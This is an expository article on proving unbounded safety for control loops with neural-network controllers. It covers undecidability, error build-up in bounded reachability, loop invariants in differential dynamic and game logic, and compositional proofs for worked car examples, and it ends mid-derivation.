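# Loop invariants and the safety of learned controllers over unbounded operation

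## Why testing and bounded analysis do not settle unbounded safety

A loop invariant is a condition on a system's state that holds when the system starts and that every pass through its main loop preserves. If the condition also excludes every dangerous state, the system is safe for as long as it runs. Computer scientists have long used loop invariants to prove programs correct. The same idea applies to computer-controlled machines, where each pass consists of a decision followed by a period of physical motion. Today a trained neural network often makes that decision, and it is not obvious that the same kind of proof still works.

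### A car in a crosswind

A classic verification problem concerns a car on a straight road in a gusting crosswind. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, revisit it with a neural network in place of the hand-written steering program. The car and the wind make up the *plant*, the physical system under control. The *controller*, or policy, is the function that takes the situation and returns an action. The *state* is the list of numbers on which the future depends. Here, those are the wind speed *w*, the car's sideways position *p* (measured from the centre line), its sideways velocity *v* and the latest sensor reading *s*.

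One *decision cycle* updates all four, with a prime marking the new value:

- the wind shifts by at most 1, so *w′* = *w* + shift;
- the car moves, so *p′* = *p* + *v* + *w′*;
- the sensor reads the position with an error of at most 0.25, so *s′* = *p′* + error;
- the controller *N* corrects the velocity, so *v′* = *v* + *N*(*s′*, *s*).

A *safety property* is a requirement that the system never enter a given set of unsafe states. For the car, the unsafe states are those off the road. *Unbounded operation* means that the property must hold however many cycles the system runs. Verification researchers call this an infinite time-horizon guarantee.

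### What the network computes

Each neuron in a feed-forward ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer usually skips the replacement. The weights and constants are fixed, so the network always returns the same output for the same input. The network is also piecewise linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant wherever the same neurons are active (have positive totals). But a network of 100 neurons, a modest size for a controller, has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

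Reading the weights does not reveal which properties the controller keeps true, partly because the network is what Daggitt and colleagues call "sub-symbolic", meaning that its knowledge is stored in numbers that do not break up into meaningful parts. *Distance* and *velocity*, by contrast, are defined in the model of the car. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the network's function as non-monotonic, non-convex and highly non-linear, so tests at the extremes of a range do not establish how the controller behaves between them.

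The other reason would remain even if we could understand the weights perfectly. "The car stays on the road" is a property of the network and plant acting on each other in an endless loop. With the same weights, a car that faces stronger gusts or has a worse sensor would have a different invariant, or no useful one.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every loop of a ReLU network and a plant, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. The proof uses the two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose instructions raise, lower or test two whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts. Schilling and Zimmermann built a ReLU network with six hidden layers and three inputs (the current line of the program and the two counters) that executes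 one instruction per pass. The plant only feeds the network's output back as its next input. The loop reaches the "halt" line exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability for every such loop would also decide halting for every two-counter machine.

### One pass, *k* cycles, every cycle

Simulation is the easiest way to get evidence about safety. Engineers pick starting states, run the loop and look for a failure. A failure proves the loop is unsafe, but runs without one show only that it stayed safe from those starting states for as long as the simulation ran.

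Tools that check the network alone cover infinitely many inputs at once. Given a region of inputs and a property of the output, they either prove that every input in the region yields a suitable output or search for one that does not. For ReLU networks and linear constraints, this problem is NP-complete, so it is decidable, but the worst cases probably take exponential time. The field is active, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each result concerns a single pass through the network, so it does not establish where the car ends up unless someone has also shown which property of the network is enough to keep the car on the road.

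*Bounded reachability* includes the plant in the analysis. The tool starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can occupy after one cycle, then after two, and so on up to a fixed horizon *k*. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for *k* cycles.

The result does not establish safety at cycle *k* + 1, because it places no constraint on what the next cycle does to the last set. A car that drifts one centimetre per cycle, with a metre to spare, is on the road for 100 cycles and off it at the 101st. Trained controllers do fail after starting safely. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of a yearly friendly competition among closed-loop tools, describes a double pendulum that starts within its limits and breaks them within eighteen control periods, and an airplane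 that does so within seven. An engineer also cannot compute a horizon long enough to be sure. If a formula could turn the weights into a number of cycles after which a loop that is still safe must remain safe, running Schilling and Zimmermann's loop for that many cycles would solve the halting problem.

Proof by induction needs no time horizon. For the crosswind car, the proof assumes that the network's output differs from −2*s′* + *s* by less than 1.25 whenever both sensor readings lie within 3.25 of the centre line, as Daggitt and colleagues require of their network. The induction uses the condition that the car is within 3 of the centre, the sensor reading is within 0.25 of the car's true position, and *p* + *v* + *w* lies between −2 and 2. That sum is the car's position in the next cycle if the wind stays constant.

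One cycle preserves the condition. The wind shifts by at most 1, so the new position is within 3 of the centre and the new reading is within 3.25, where the requirement on the network applies. Substituting the network's output into the equations cancels the positions. The new value of *p* + *v* + *w* then consists of the network's deviation (less than 1.25), twice the new sensor error (at most 0.5) and the old sensor error (at most 0.25), so the total is again less than 2. A car that starts at rest on the centre line, in still air and with an accurate sensor, satisfies the condition, so it stays within 3 of the centre forever. The argument does not depend on the number of cycles, but it does require someone to find the sum *p* + *v* + *w*.

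### How error builds up in reachability

The second weakness of bounded reachability is that its error accumulates, often causing problems well before the chosen horizon. The exact set of reachable states soon becomes complicated, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape, such as an axis-aligned box. This enclosure includes states that the system cannot reach. The next cycle starts from the enclosure, so it carries the error forward and adds more.

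Rotation is the simplest case. When a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If an analysis replaces the square with this box after every rotation, then after twenty rotations the computed square is 1,024 times as wide as the real one, which has stayed the same size.

Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, worked through an example with no neural network in it, a linear filter:

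*xₙ* = 1.8 *xₙ₋₁* − 0.9 *xₙ₋₂* + 0.047 (*uₙ₋₂* + *uₙ₋₁* + *uₙ*)

The inputs *u* vary between 9.95 and 10.05, *x₀* is 0, and *x₁* lies between 1 and 1.1. The filter settles near 14 in simulation. Interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound at each step, gives a very different result.

| Step | Simulated value | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 0.19 |
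| 3 | 6.42 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 13.60 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 22.46 | 117 |
| 20 | 9.15 | about 323,000 |
| 30 | 17.02 | about 888 million |

In the real filter, *xₙ₋₁* and *xₙ₋₂* are linked, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the uncertainty. Interval arithmetic lets them vary independently, so their widths add despite the minus sign. Each new width is 1.8 times the last, plus 0.9 times the one before, plus 0.0141. In the long run, the width grows about 2.2-fold per step, while real deviations shrink by about 5 percent per step.

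Neural control loops have the same problem, with an additional source of error. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. *One-step error* arises within a cycle, for instance when a tool bounds the network's action over a whole region of states without tracking which action goes with which state. *Multi-step error* arises between cycles, when the tool rounds the result up to boxes or grid cells before starting the next cycle. Each kind of error increases the other. In the paper's illustration, the earlier method marks all nine cells of a small grid as reachable after two steps, although the true set would fit in fewer than three cells.

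The remedy is to round less often. Revol notes that computing only every *k*-th value, for a suitable *k*, makes the filter's intervals converge. Cai and colleagues similarly unroll several cycles of a neural loop into one large network and bound it in a single calculation. On a taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175 percent larger than theirs. Specialists call the step-by-step calculation *concrete* reachability and the joint one *symbolic*. The symbolic calculation is tighter, but *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) notes that it is hard to scale, since each cycle adds a copy of the network and the plant to the problem.

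### Bounded analysis in late 2026

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) shows how far the approach now reaches. It presents a solver called CLIPPER, which represents all the cycles of a run as one graph and computes linear bounds through it. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, CLIPPER splits the problem and tries again on each part. It can split the range of a state variable at any cycle, or split on whether a neuron is active. The best tools for checking networks alone also use this technique, called *branch and bound*. CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default and symbolic reachability where that fails.

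The test set had 12 problems on nine systems. Some problems require the system to avoid a danger, and others require it to reach a goal in time.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Outcome with CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 cycles, 5 s | certified in 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, problem 1 | 4 | 20 cycles, 20 s | certified in 0.7 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, problems 2 and 3 | 4 | 10 cycles, 5 s | specification does not hold |
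| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 cycles, 10 s | certified in 79.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 cycles, 1 s | specification does not hold |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 cycles, 2 s | specification does not hold |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 cycles, 3 s | certified in 3.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 cycles, 5 s | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 cycles, 40 s | inconclusive |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 30 cycles, 6 s | certified in 865.1 s and 105.5 s |

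CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications that hold. It also computed reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications fail, so it solved 10 of the 12 problems in total. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight. On several problems, CLIPPER was hundreds of times faster than its closest predecessors. But the longest horizon was 40 seconds, and the largest network had about 500 neurons. The cruise-control certificate covers the five seconds after the car in front brakes.

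The certificates also concern a simplified plant. Following the competition's guidelines, Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with one straight-line jump per cycle, which can change the result. In the continuous-time competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, CORA proved the pendulum specification and both of the cart specifications that fail in the table, as well as the quadrotor specification. It failed on the docking problem there too. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition.

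Surprisingly, most of the error that mattered in these 12 problems came from the plant, not the network, so CLIPPER never split on a neuron. In the unicycle's controller, only 7 of 500 neurons could be either active or inactive during the first pass.

Bounded analysis can leave many cases unresolved when the network is larger. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to the emergency braking system of Cai and colleagues, in which a convolutional network must use generated images of an obstacle to stop the car in time. The earlier work had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 neither refuted by simulation nor proved safe. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752. Braking also suits bounded analysis because the episode ends when the car stops. Lane keeping has no such natural end, so a proof over a longer horizon still does not show that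 the car is safe afterward.

The crosswind car is an easy case for induction because it has only four state variables, motion in discrete jumps and a convenient cancellation. It doesn't show whether induction works for learned controllers in general, where the physics is continuous and someone must still check the condition on a real network, or how to find the invariant. Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem implies that any way of finding invariants, whether by a person, a numerical search or a language model, will fail on some safe loops. For plants as simple as theirs, a long enough search will expose any unsafe loop. If every safe loop had an invariant in some language that a machine could check, trying all candidates in turn would eventually confirm any safe loop. The two searches together would then decide whether any such loop is safe, which the theorem shows to be undecidable.

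## How a loop invariant proves safety for any number of repetitions

The crosswind car moved in jumps, one per cycle. A real car keeps moving while its controller waits for the next decision, so a proof about it has to cover both the decisions and the motion between them. The computer scientist André Platzer developed a notation for describing both. It resembles a small programming language whose statements can include differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes.

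### Programs with physics in them

In *Hybrid Systems & Games*, Platzer builds *hybrid programs* from the constructs below. The dual operator is used only in games. Greek letters stand for whole programs. A prime now marks a rate of change, although it marked a new value for the crosswind car.

| Notation | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | assignment | give *x* the value of *e* |
| ?*Q* | test | continue only if *Q* is true |
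| *x*′ = *f*(*x*) & *Q* | differential equation | let *x* change at the rate *f*(*x*) for some length of time, while *Q* stays true |
| *α* ∪ *β* | choice | run *α* or run *β* |
| *α*; *β* | sequence | run *α*, then *β* |
| *α*\* | loop | repeat *α* any finite number of times, including zero |
| *α*ᵈ | dual | swap the two players' roles in *α* |

Take a car that is *d* metres from a barrier and approaching it at speed *v*:

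*car* = (*a* := −5 ∪ *a* := 2); *drive*

*drive* = *t* := 0; {*d*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ 1 and *v* ≥ 0}

In each pass of the loop, the controller either brakes at 5 m/s² or accelerates at 2 m/s². The car then moves for up to one second, measured by the clock *t*. The condition *v* ≥ 0 ends the motion when the car stops, because brakes do not push a car backward.

This program leaves open which action the controller takes, how long each stretch of motion lasts and how many times the loop repeats. The formula [*α*]*P* means that *P* is true after every run of *α*, and ⟨*α*⟩*P* means that *P* is true after at least one run. The car is safe if [*car*\*] *d* ≥ 0 is true. For this program the formula is false, because in one of the runs the car accelerates all the way into the barrier.

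A hybrid program doesn't specify who makes its choices. In a *hybrid game*, two players called Angel and Demon divide them. Angel makes every choice except those inside a dual, which pass to Demon, and a second dual inside the first returns them to Angel. Platzer (2014), in *Differential Game Logic*, compares the dual operator to turning a chessboard around so that the players swap sides. The formula ⟨*α*⟩*P* means that Angel has a *winning strategy*, a way of choosing that makes *P* true at the end whatever Demon does. The formula [*α*]*P* means that Demon has such a strategy for *P*. In a program without duals, Angel makes all the choices, so the formulas keep their earlier meanings. ⟨*α*⟩*P* is then true if some run ends in *P*, and [*α*]*P* is true only if every run does. Platzer also proved that from every state exactly one of the players can win. In the safety games here, Angel plays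 the controller and Demon plays the environment.

### The loop rule

Suppose that a system starts in a state satisfying some condition *Γ*, and that *P* is the safety property. To prove that *P* is true after any number of passes through *α*, it is enough to find a condition *J* that meets three *proof obligations*:

- **Initialization:** every state that satisfies *Γ* also satisfies *J*.
- **Preservation:** if *J* is true before a pass, it is true after every run of that pass. In symbols, *J* → [*α*]*J*.
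- **Safety:** every state that satisfies *J* also satisfies *P*.

A short induction proves that this rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Let *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the states at the start of any run of the loop and after each of its first *n* passes. By initialization, *s*₀ satisfies *J*. By preservation, if *s*ₖ satisfies *J*, then so does *s*ₖ₊₁. So *s*ₙ satisfies *J* for every *n*, and by safety it also satisfies *P*. Preservation is the only premise that involves running the loop, and it involves only a single pass.

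The safety property itself is rarely a suitable *J*. Platzer's *Control Loops & Invariants* gives a purely arithmetic example with the loop body *x* := *x* + *y*; *y* := *x* − 2*y*. The loop starts with *x* at least 8 and *y* between 0 and 5, and *x* must never become negative.

| Candidate for *J* | Result of one pass |
|---|---|
| *x* ≥ 0 | fails: from *x* = 0, *y* = −1, the new *x* is −1 |
| *x* ≥ 8 and 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 5 | fails: from *x* = 8, *y* = 0, the new *y* is 8 |
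| *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0 | fails: from *x* = 0, *y* = 1, the new *y* is −1 |
| *x* ≥ *y* and *y* ≥ 0 | preserved |

The safety property *x* ≥ 0 is not an invariant because it includes states from which the next pass makes *x* negative. The starting condition is not one either, because the system leaves it on the first pass. The last candidate, *x* ≥ *y* ≥ 0, is an invariant. Each pass replaces *x* with *x* + *y* and *y* with *x* − *y*. The new *y* is not negative because *x* ≥ *y*, and the new *x* is at least the new *y* because *y* ≥ 0.

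Preservation has to hold from every state in *J*, so its proof cannot assume the starting condition. Platzer's example is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in each pass. If the proof could assume *x* = 0 before every pass, then each pass would keep *x* ≤ 1, and the rule would give the false result that the counter never exceeds 1. The counter reaches 2 on the second pass. The proof can still use facts about constants, such as the strength of the brakes, because no pass changes them, and it can include them in *J*.

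### The braking car

The car's safety property, *d* ≥ 0, is not preserved either. When *d* = 1 m and *v* = 10 m/s, the property holds, but a car that brakes at *B* = 5 m/s² needs *v*²/(2*B*) = 10 m to stop. Even under full braking, it passes the barrier about a tenth of a second later.

A better candidate requires the car to have room to stop:

*J*: *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*

Safety follows because a square is never negative, so *J* implies *d* ≥ 0. Initialization becomes an assumption that the car starts far enough away for its speed.

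Braking preserves *J* for as long as it lasts because the margin 2*Bd* − *v*², which *J* requires to be at least zero, stays constant. During braking, *d* changes at the rate −*v* and *v* at the rate −*B*. The term 2*Bd* therefore changes at the rate −2*Bv*, which cancels the +2*Bv* from −*v*². This calculation uses only the rates, without solving for the car's position at time *t*. Platzer calls the technique a *differential invariant*, and it matters most for physics whose equations have no convenient solution. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stopping-distance term for a train with air brakes and speed-dependent resistance, which only slows the train further. It initially requires the distance to the end of the permitted track to exceed *v*²/(2*b*₀), where *b*₀ is the strength of the normal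 brake.

Acceleration doesn't always preserve *J*. A car at 10 m/s with 20 metres to go satisfies *J*, since 100 ≤ 200. If it accelerates for a second, it is 9 metres from the barrier at 12 m/s and needs 14.4 metres to stop, so no later decision can prevent a collision. To accelerate safely for one second from 10 m/s, the car needs 25.4 metres, of which it covers 11 during that second and 14.4 while braking afterward.

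| Action for 1 s, from 10 m/s | Distance covered | Speed afterward | Distance then needed to stop | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 10 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 25.4 m |

For a maximum acceleration *A* and a maximum time *T* between decisions, the same reasoning gives a general condition for accelerating:

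*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*)

A cycle that ends early is also safe, because the margin shrinks at the rate 2(*A* + *B*)*v* while the car accelerates and so is smallest at the end of the full second. If the program tests this condition before *a* := 2, then every run of the pass preserves *J*, and the loop rule proves that the car never reaches the far side of the barrier, however many decisions the controller makes. The test is a simple *control envelope*, a rule that gives the safe actions in each state.

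### Letting Demon decide when to stop

In a game, someone has to decide how many times the loop repeats. If Angel did, she could win a safety game by stopping at once. Safety over unbounded operation calls for a *Demonic loop*, in which Demon decides after each pass whether to go on. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, define it with two duals:

*α*^× = {{*α*ᵈ}\*}ᵈ

The outer dual swaps the two players' choices, which gives Demon the decision to repeat. The inner dual swaps the choices within the body back, so only control of the repetition changes.

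Platzer's axioms connect this loop with the all-runs formula. A player who takes over the opponent's side of a game takes over the opponent's prospects as well, so ⟨*β*ᵈ⟩*P* is equivalent to [*β*]*P*. Applied to the outer dual, this gives

⟨*α*^×⟩*P* ↔ [{*α*ᵈ}\*]*P*

If Angel makes no choices in the loop body, then *α* is *β*ᵈ for some ordinary hybrid program *β*. The two inner duals cancel, and the right-hand side becomes [*β*\*]*P*. The all-runs formula therefore describes a game in which Demon makes every choice.

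Only the preservation condition of the loop rule changes. It becomes *J* → ⟨*α*⟩*J*, meaning that from every state in *J*, Angel has a strategy that ensures a single pass ends in *J*. She plays such a strategy in every pass, so the same induction shows that *J* is true whenever Demon stops.

Demon must eventually stop. In *Winning & Proving Hybrid Games*, Platzer explains why with a game he calls a filibuster. Angel decides when to end the loop, Demon sets *x* to 0 or 1 in each pass, and Angel wants *x* to be 0 at the end. Demon sets it to 1 every time. If Angel could continue forever, nobody would win or lose. Because every play must end after finitely many steps, she loses unless *x* is 0 at the start and she stops immediately.

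A proof that covers any finite number of passes is enough to show that a machine that never switches off stays safe. If an endless run entered an unsafe state, it would do so during some particular pass, say the 4,000th. Demon could then have ended the game after 4,000 passes and won, which contradicts the theorem that Angel wins. This argument does not extend to reaching a goal, because a system can approach a goal forever without reaching it. Under Platzer's rules, reaching a winning state only in the limit does not count as a win.

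This argument covers the states at the end of each pass, but a collision can happen during a pass. In *drive*, the motion may last any time from zero to one second. If Demon chooses the duration, he can cut the motion short at any moment and then end the loop, so a proof that the car is safe at the end of every pass also covers each moment between decisions. Bohrer and Platzer rely on this for a car much like the one above.

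A model with passes of a fixed length lacks that protection. Suppose every pass takes exactly two seconds and a braking car can roll backward. The car starts 1 metre before the barrier at 4 m/s and decelerates at 4 m/s². After one second it is 1 metre past the barrier, but after two seconds it is back at its starting point, so its position at the end of the pass appears safe. The crosswind car's proof has the same limitation because its model contains no positions between jumps. To cover these intermediate moments, a proof must either let the duration vary or show that *J* stays true throughout the motion, as the constant margin does under braking.

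Because durations can vary, Demon could make the first pass last one second and each later pass half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many passes fit into two seconds. When Angel has to reach a goal, Bohrer and Platzer rule out this "Zeno" behaviour by requiring each pass to last at least half the maximum time. They leave the requirement out of the safety theorem because even Zeno runs are safe.

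### Some safe strategy, or this controller

So far the braking car's controller has been a short rule. Suppose that Angel controls the acceleration instead and may pick any value between −5 and 2. With *a* := \* for "choose any value of *a*", the safety theorem is

*v*² ≤ 2*Bd* → ⟨(*a* := \*; ?(−5 ≤ *a* ≤ 2); *drive*ᵈ)^×⟩ *d* ≥ 0

This is easy to prove by having Angel brake in every pass. But the theorem shows only that a safe way of driving exists. A network trained to arrive quickly might accelerate when the car is moving at 10 m/s with 20 metres to go, which would cause a crash without contradicting the theorem.

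To certify the network, someone must remove Angel's choice and write *a* := *N*(*d*, *v*) in its place, where *N* is the function that the network computes. An assignment involves no choice, so only Demon's choices remain, and the game reduces to an all-runs formula about an ordinary hybrid program:

*v*² ≤ 2*Bd* → [(*a* := *N*(*d*, *v*); *drive*)\*] *d* ≥ 0

Preservation now requires that, for every distance and speed with *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*, the acceleration *N* returns keeps *v*² ≤ 2*Bd* true for up to a second of motion. Angel's proof supplies a promising *J* but no evidence about *N*. If the network fails the condition, the car might still be safe, because the failures could all lie in states the loop never reaches from its actual starting points. Proving this would take a smaller invariant, suited to the network's actual behavior.

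Sometimes a system is safe whatever its controller does. One example from Kabra and colleagues is a chemical reactor in which Demon decides when to switch the reaction on and off, and the temperature must stay below a maximum. While the reaction runs, the temperature *temp* rises at a rate *k*₁*r* and the amount *q* of a reactant falls at a rate *k*₂*r*, where *r* depends on the temperature and on what remains in the tank. The quantity *k*₂*temp* + *k*₁*q* therefore never changes. If it starts at or below *k*₂ times the maximum temperature, the reactor can use up all of the reactant without overheating. This proof covers every controller, including any neural network, but it depends on the operators putting in little enough reactant at the start.

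Proving that a safe strategy exists does not always provide one. Platzer's *differential game logic*, the system of axioms and rules for these formulas, is classical, so a proof may rule out the possibility that Angel has no winning strategy, yet give no way to compute her moves. In Bohrer and Platzer's *constructive* version, each proof that Angel can win corresponds to a program that plays her winning strategy.

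This restricts Angel to what a computer can compute. A computer can approximate two real numbers to more and more digits, but if they are equal, it may never be able to confirm it. A constructive strategy therefore can't depend on testing whether the car is exactly at its goal. It can use the smaller or larger of two numbers, which a program can approximate to any precision, or a comparison with some tolerance. Bohrer and Platzer used these methods to prove that a car can stop exactly at a goal without ever passing it. They required the car to reach the goal as well as not pass it, because a car that never moved would meet the second requirement alone.

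Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, show how to turn a winning strategy into an ordinary hybrid program by writing Angel's moves into the game. Their example is a cart with a player on each side. In every pass Demon picks a force *L* of −1 or 1, then Angel picks a force *R* of −1 or 1, and the cart moves at the velocity *L* + *R* for as long as Demon likes. Angel can keep the cart where it is by choosing the opposite of Demon's force. With *R* := −*L* in place of her choice, the game becomes

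{(*L* := −1 ∪ *L* := 1); *R* := −*L*; {*x*′ = *L* + *R*}}\*

The cart's position stays the same in all runs of this program. Bohrer and Platzer prove that the conversion works in general, so a constructive existence proof yields a certified controller. However, the certified controller is the one in the proof. A network that learned from data is a different function, so it needs its own proof that it preserves the invariant, or a proof that its actions stay within limits already known to be safe.

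### What the theory promises

Soundness means that every statement the rules prove is true, and *completeness* means that the rules can prove every true statement. No system of checkable rules for hybrid programs can be fully complete, but Platzer proved that differential game logic is complete *relative to* any sufficiently expressive logic. Given all the true statements of that logic as axioms, the rules can prove every true statement about hybrid games. For hybrid programs, the true statements about differential equations are enough. Loops, choices and opposing players therefore add no unprovable truths beyond those already in the underlying logic.

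In a sense, every safe loop has an invariant. Let *J* be the formula [*α*\*]*P*, which describes the states from which the loop is safe forever. If the loop is safe, every starting state satisfies *J*. Platzer's iteration axiom, [*α*\*]*P* ↔ *P* ∧ [*α*][*α*\*]*P* (with ∧ for "and"), implies that each repetition preserves *J* and that *J* implies *P*. This choice of *J* is useless in practice because it is defined in terms of the loop itself. The hard part is expressing *J*, or a smaller set of states that still works, in arithmetic that a machine can check.

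In the braking game, the states from which Angel can win are easy to describe. A car moving toward the barrier with *v*² > 2*Bd* will hit it even under full braking, so Angel can win exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*. With a neural network in control, the set of states from which the system stays safe may have no short description.

Computing the set step by step may never finish. The procedure starts with all safe states, removes those from which Demon can force the system out in one pass, and repeats. Platzer proved that for some games, even the states left after infinitely many rounds still include losing ones, so the removal would have to continue from there.

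Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem implies that no algorithm can find a suitable *J* for every safe loop. Platzer adds that hybrid systems are not even *semidecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can eventually confirm every true statement about them without ever confirming a false one. Both results concern algorithms that must handle all cases, so they don't determine how hard any particular loop is. A computer can check the braking car's obligations without help because they reduce to polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers, which is decidable.

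Undecidability doesn't show that finding invariants requires human insight, because people who use a given proof system face the same limit as programs that use it. Either could move to a stronger system. Whether people or machines are better at finding invariants for the loops that engineers care about is an empirical question.

*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, June 2026) removes much of the work that remains after someone has found *J*. It proves that *differential dynamic logic*, the version of the logic without games, is complete for *robust* loop invariants, provided that the equations are polynomial, the sets of states are bounded and the time per pass is limited. Preservation is robust if the motion carries every state of *J* from which a pass can begin, including those on the edge, into the interior of *J* at all later times in the pass.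 An algorithm is then certain to find a proof.

Platzer and Qian's example is a cart that must stay within 2 units of the centre. At 1 unit or more from the centre, the controller sends it back at speed 1. Closer in, it may move at any velocity between −1 and 1. Each pass through the loop lasts up to half a second. The invariant *J* limits both position and velocity to between −2 and 2. A cart at position −2 with velocity 1 is on the edge of this set, but it immediately moves inward. Earlier completeness theorems required a gap between the starting states and the unsafe states from the first moment. They therefore can't be used to prove that each pass preserves *J*, because a pass may start on the edge of *J*. Platzer and Qian require the gap only after the motion has begun.

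They also give an algorithm that doesn't require knowing in advance whether the motion is robustly safe. For any chosen level of disturbance, it either proves robust safety or correctly reports that a disturbance of that size could make the system unsafe. Without the robustness condition, a complete method would have to solve the bounded Skolem–Pisot problem, a question known to be difficult about when solutions of linear differential equations reach zero.

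The theorem takes *J* as given. Trying every candidate in turn would eventually verify any loop that has a robust invariant, but there are too many candidates for this to be practical.

The braking car's invariant is not robust. Under full braking the margin 2*Bd* − *v*² stays constant, so a car on the edge of *J* follows the edge until it stops exactly at the barrier. The proof still holds because the arithmetic is exact, but a real car with slightly worn brakes would hit the barrier. An engineer could instead assume a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² when the car can achieve 5, and use the invariant *v*² ≤ 8*d*. The new margin, 8*d* − *v*², then grows at the rate 2*v* during full braking, so the car moves away from the edge until it stops. At 10 m/s, the new invariant requires the car to be 2.5 metres farther from the barrier.

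## Putting a neural network inside the loop

When a neural network replaces a hand-written controller, only the preservation obligation of the loop rule changes. Let *x* be the state, *N*(*x*) the action that the network chooses there, and *F*(*x*, *u*) the state one decision cycle later if the action is *u*. The obligation is then

*J*(*x*) → *J*(*F*(*x*, *N*(*x*)))

for every state *x* and for every gust, sensor error or other disturbance that the model allows.

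The network appears in this formula only as a function from states to actions. Reordering its neurons, or replacing it with a different network that returns the same outputs, would not change whether the formula is true. The proof therefore requires an invariant of the system's states and some fact about the network's outputs, but not an interpretation of any weight or neuron. The weights are used only as input to the program that checks the outputs. Daggitt and colleagues, whose proofs treat the network as a black box, know of no practical case in which such a proof has to reason about the network's internals. They suspect that if meaningful internal structure did matter, the network would divide into parts with their own specifications.

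### Two ways to prove preservation

The direct way is to substitute the network into the formula and give the result to a general-purpose SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula or proves that there are none. Here the solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a state in *J* from which one cycle leads outside *J*. If it proves that there are none, *J* is an invariant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a network verifier, describes this as a natural formulation, which makes verification a nonlinear satisfiability problem.

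A single formula that contains both the network and the plant can be hard to solve. The network contributes thousands of simple pieces, while the plant may contribute products, sines or differential equations, and a solver that handles one well may handle the other badly. If either changes, the solver has to start again.

The *compositional* way divides the problem where the network meets the rest of the system. Daggitt and colleagues write *W* for the model of the physical world, *S* for the conventional software around the network and Φ for the safety property. They look for a *network specification* ψ, a property of the network's inputs and outputs, that makes two statements true:

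- ψ(*N*)
- for every function *f*, ψ(*f*) → Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*)))

Substituting *N* for *f* gives Φ(*W*(*S*(*N*))), the safety of the real system. A network verifier can prove the first statement without information about the plant. People usually prove the second in an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks every step of a proof. This second proof contains the loop invariant and covers a whole class of controllers, so if engineers retrain the network, they only have to check ψ(*N*) again.

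But someone has to find ψ, and a poor choice can make verification fail for safe networks. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) examines what kind of condition is enough and constructs it automatically, calling it a *bridge predicate*. A predicate about the outputs alone may not be enough. In one example, the invariant requires a state variable to stay between 0 and 3, and the controller always outputs 1 or −1. Knowing this doesn't prove that the variable stays in range, because whether an output is safe depends on the state.

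If *J* is an invariant, there is always a predicate ψ relating the network's outputs to its inputs that suffices for the proof, because ψ can describe everything the network does on *J*. Dividing the proof therefore never makes it impossible, but a ψ that describes everything brings back the original problem. The division saves work when ψ is much simpler than the network, as it is for the crosswind car.

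### The crosswind car in full

The opening example assumed the car's invariant and its network specification, but both follow from the width of the road. A prime again marks a new value. In each cycle the car moves by *v* + *w′*, and the controller then adds *N*(*s′*, *s*) to the velocity. The wind shifts by at most 1, the sensor error is at most 0.25, and the road extends 3 units on each side of the centre line.

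Suppose that the controller has just set the velocity. The car's next position will be *p* + *v* + *w* plus a shift in the wind that the controller cannot foresee. To stay on the road whatever the shift, the car needs a margin of 1:

|*p* + *v* + *w*| < 2

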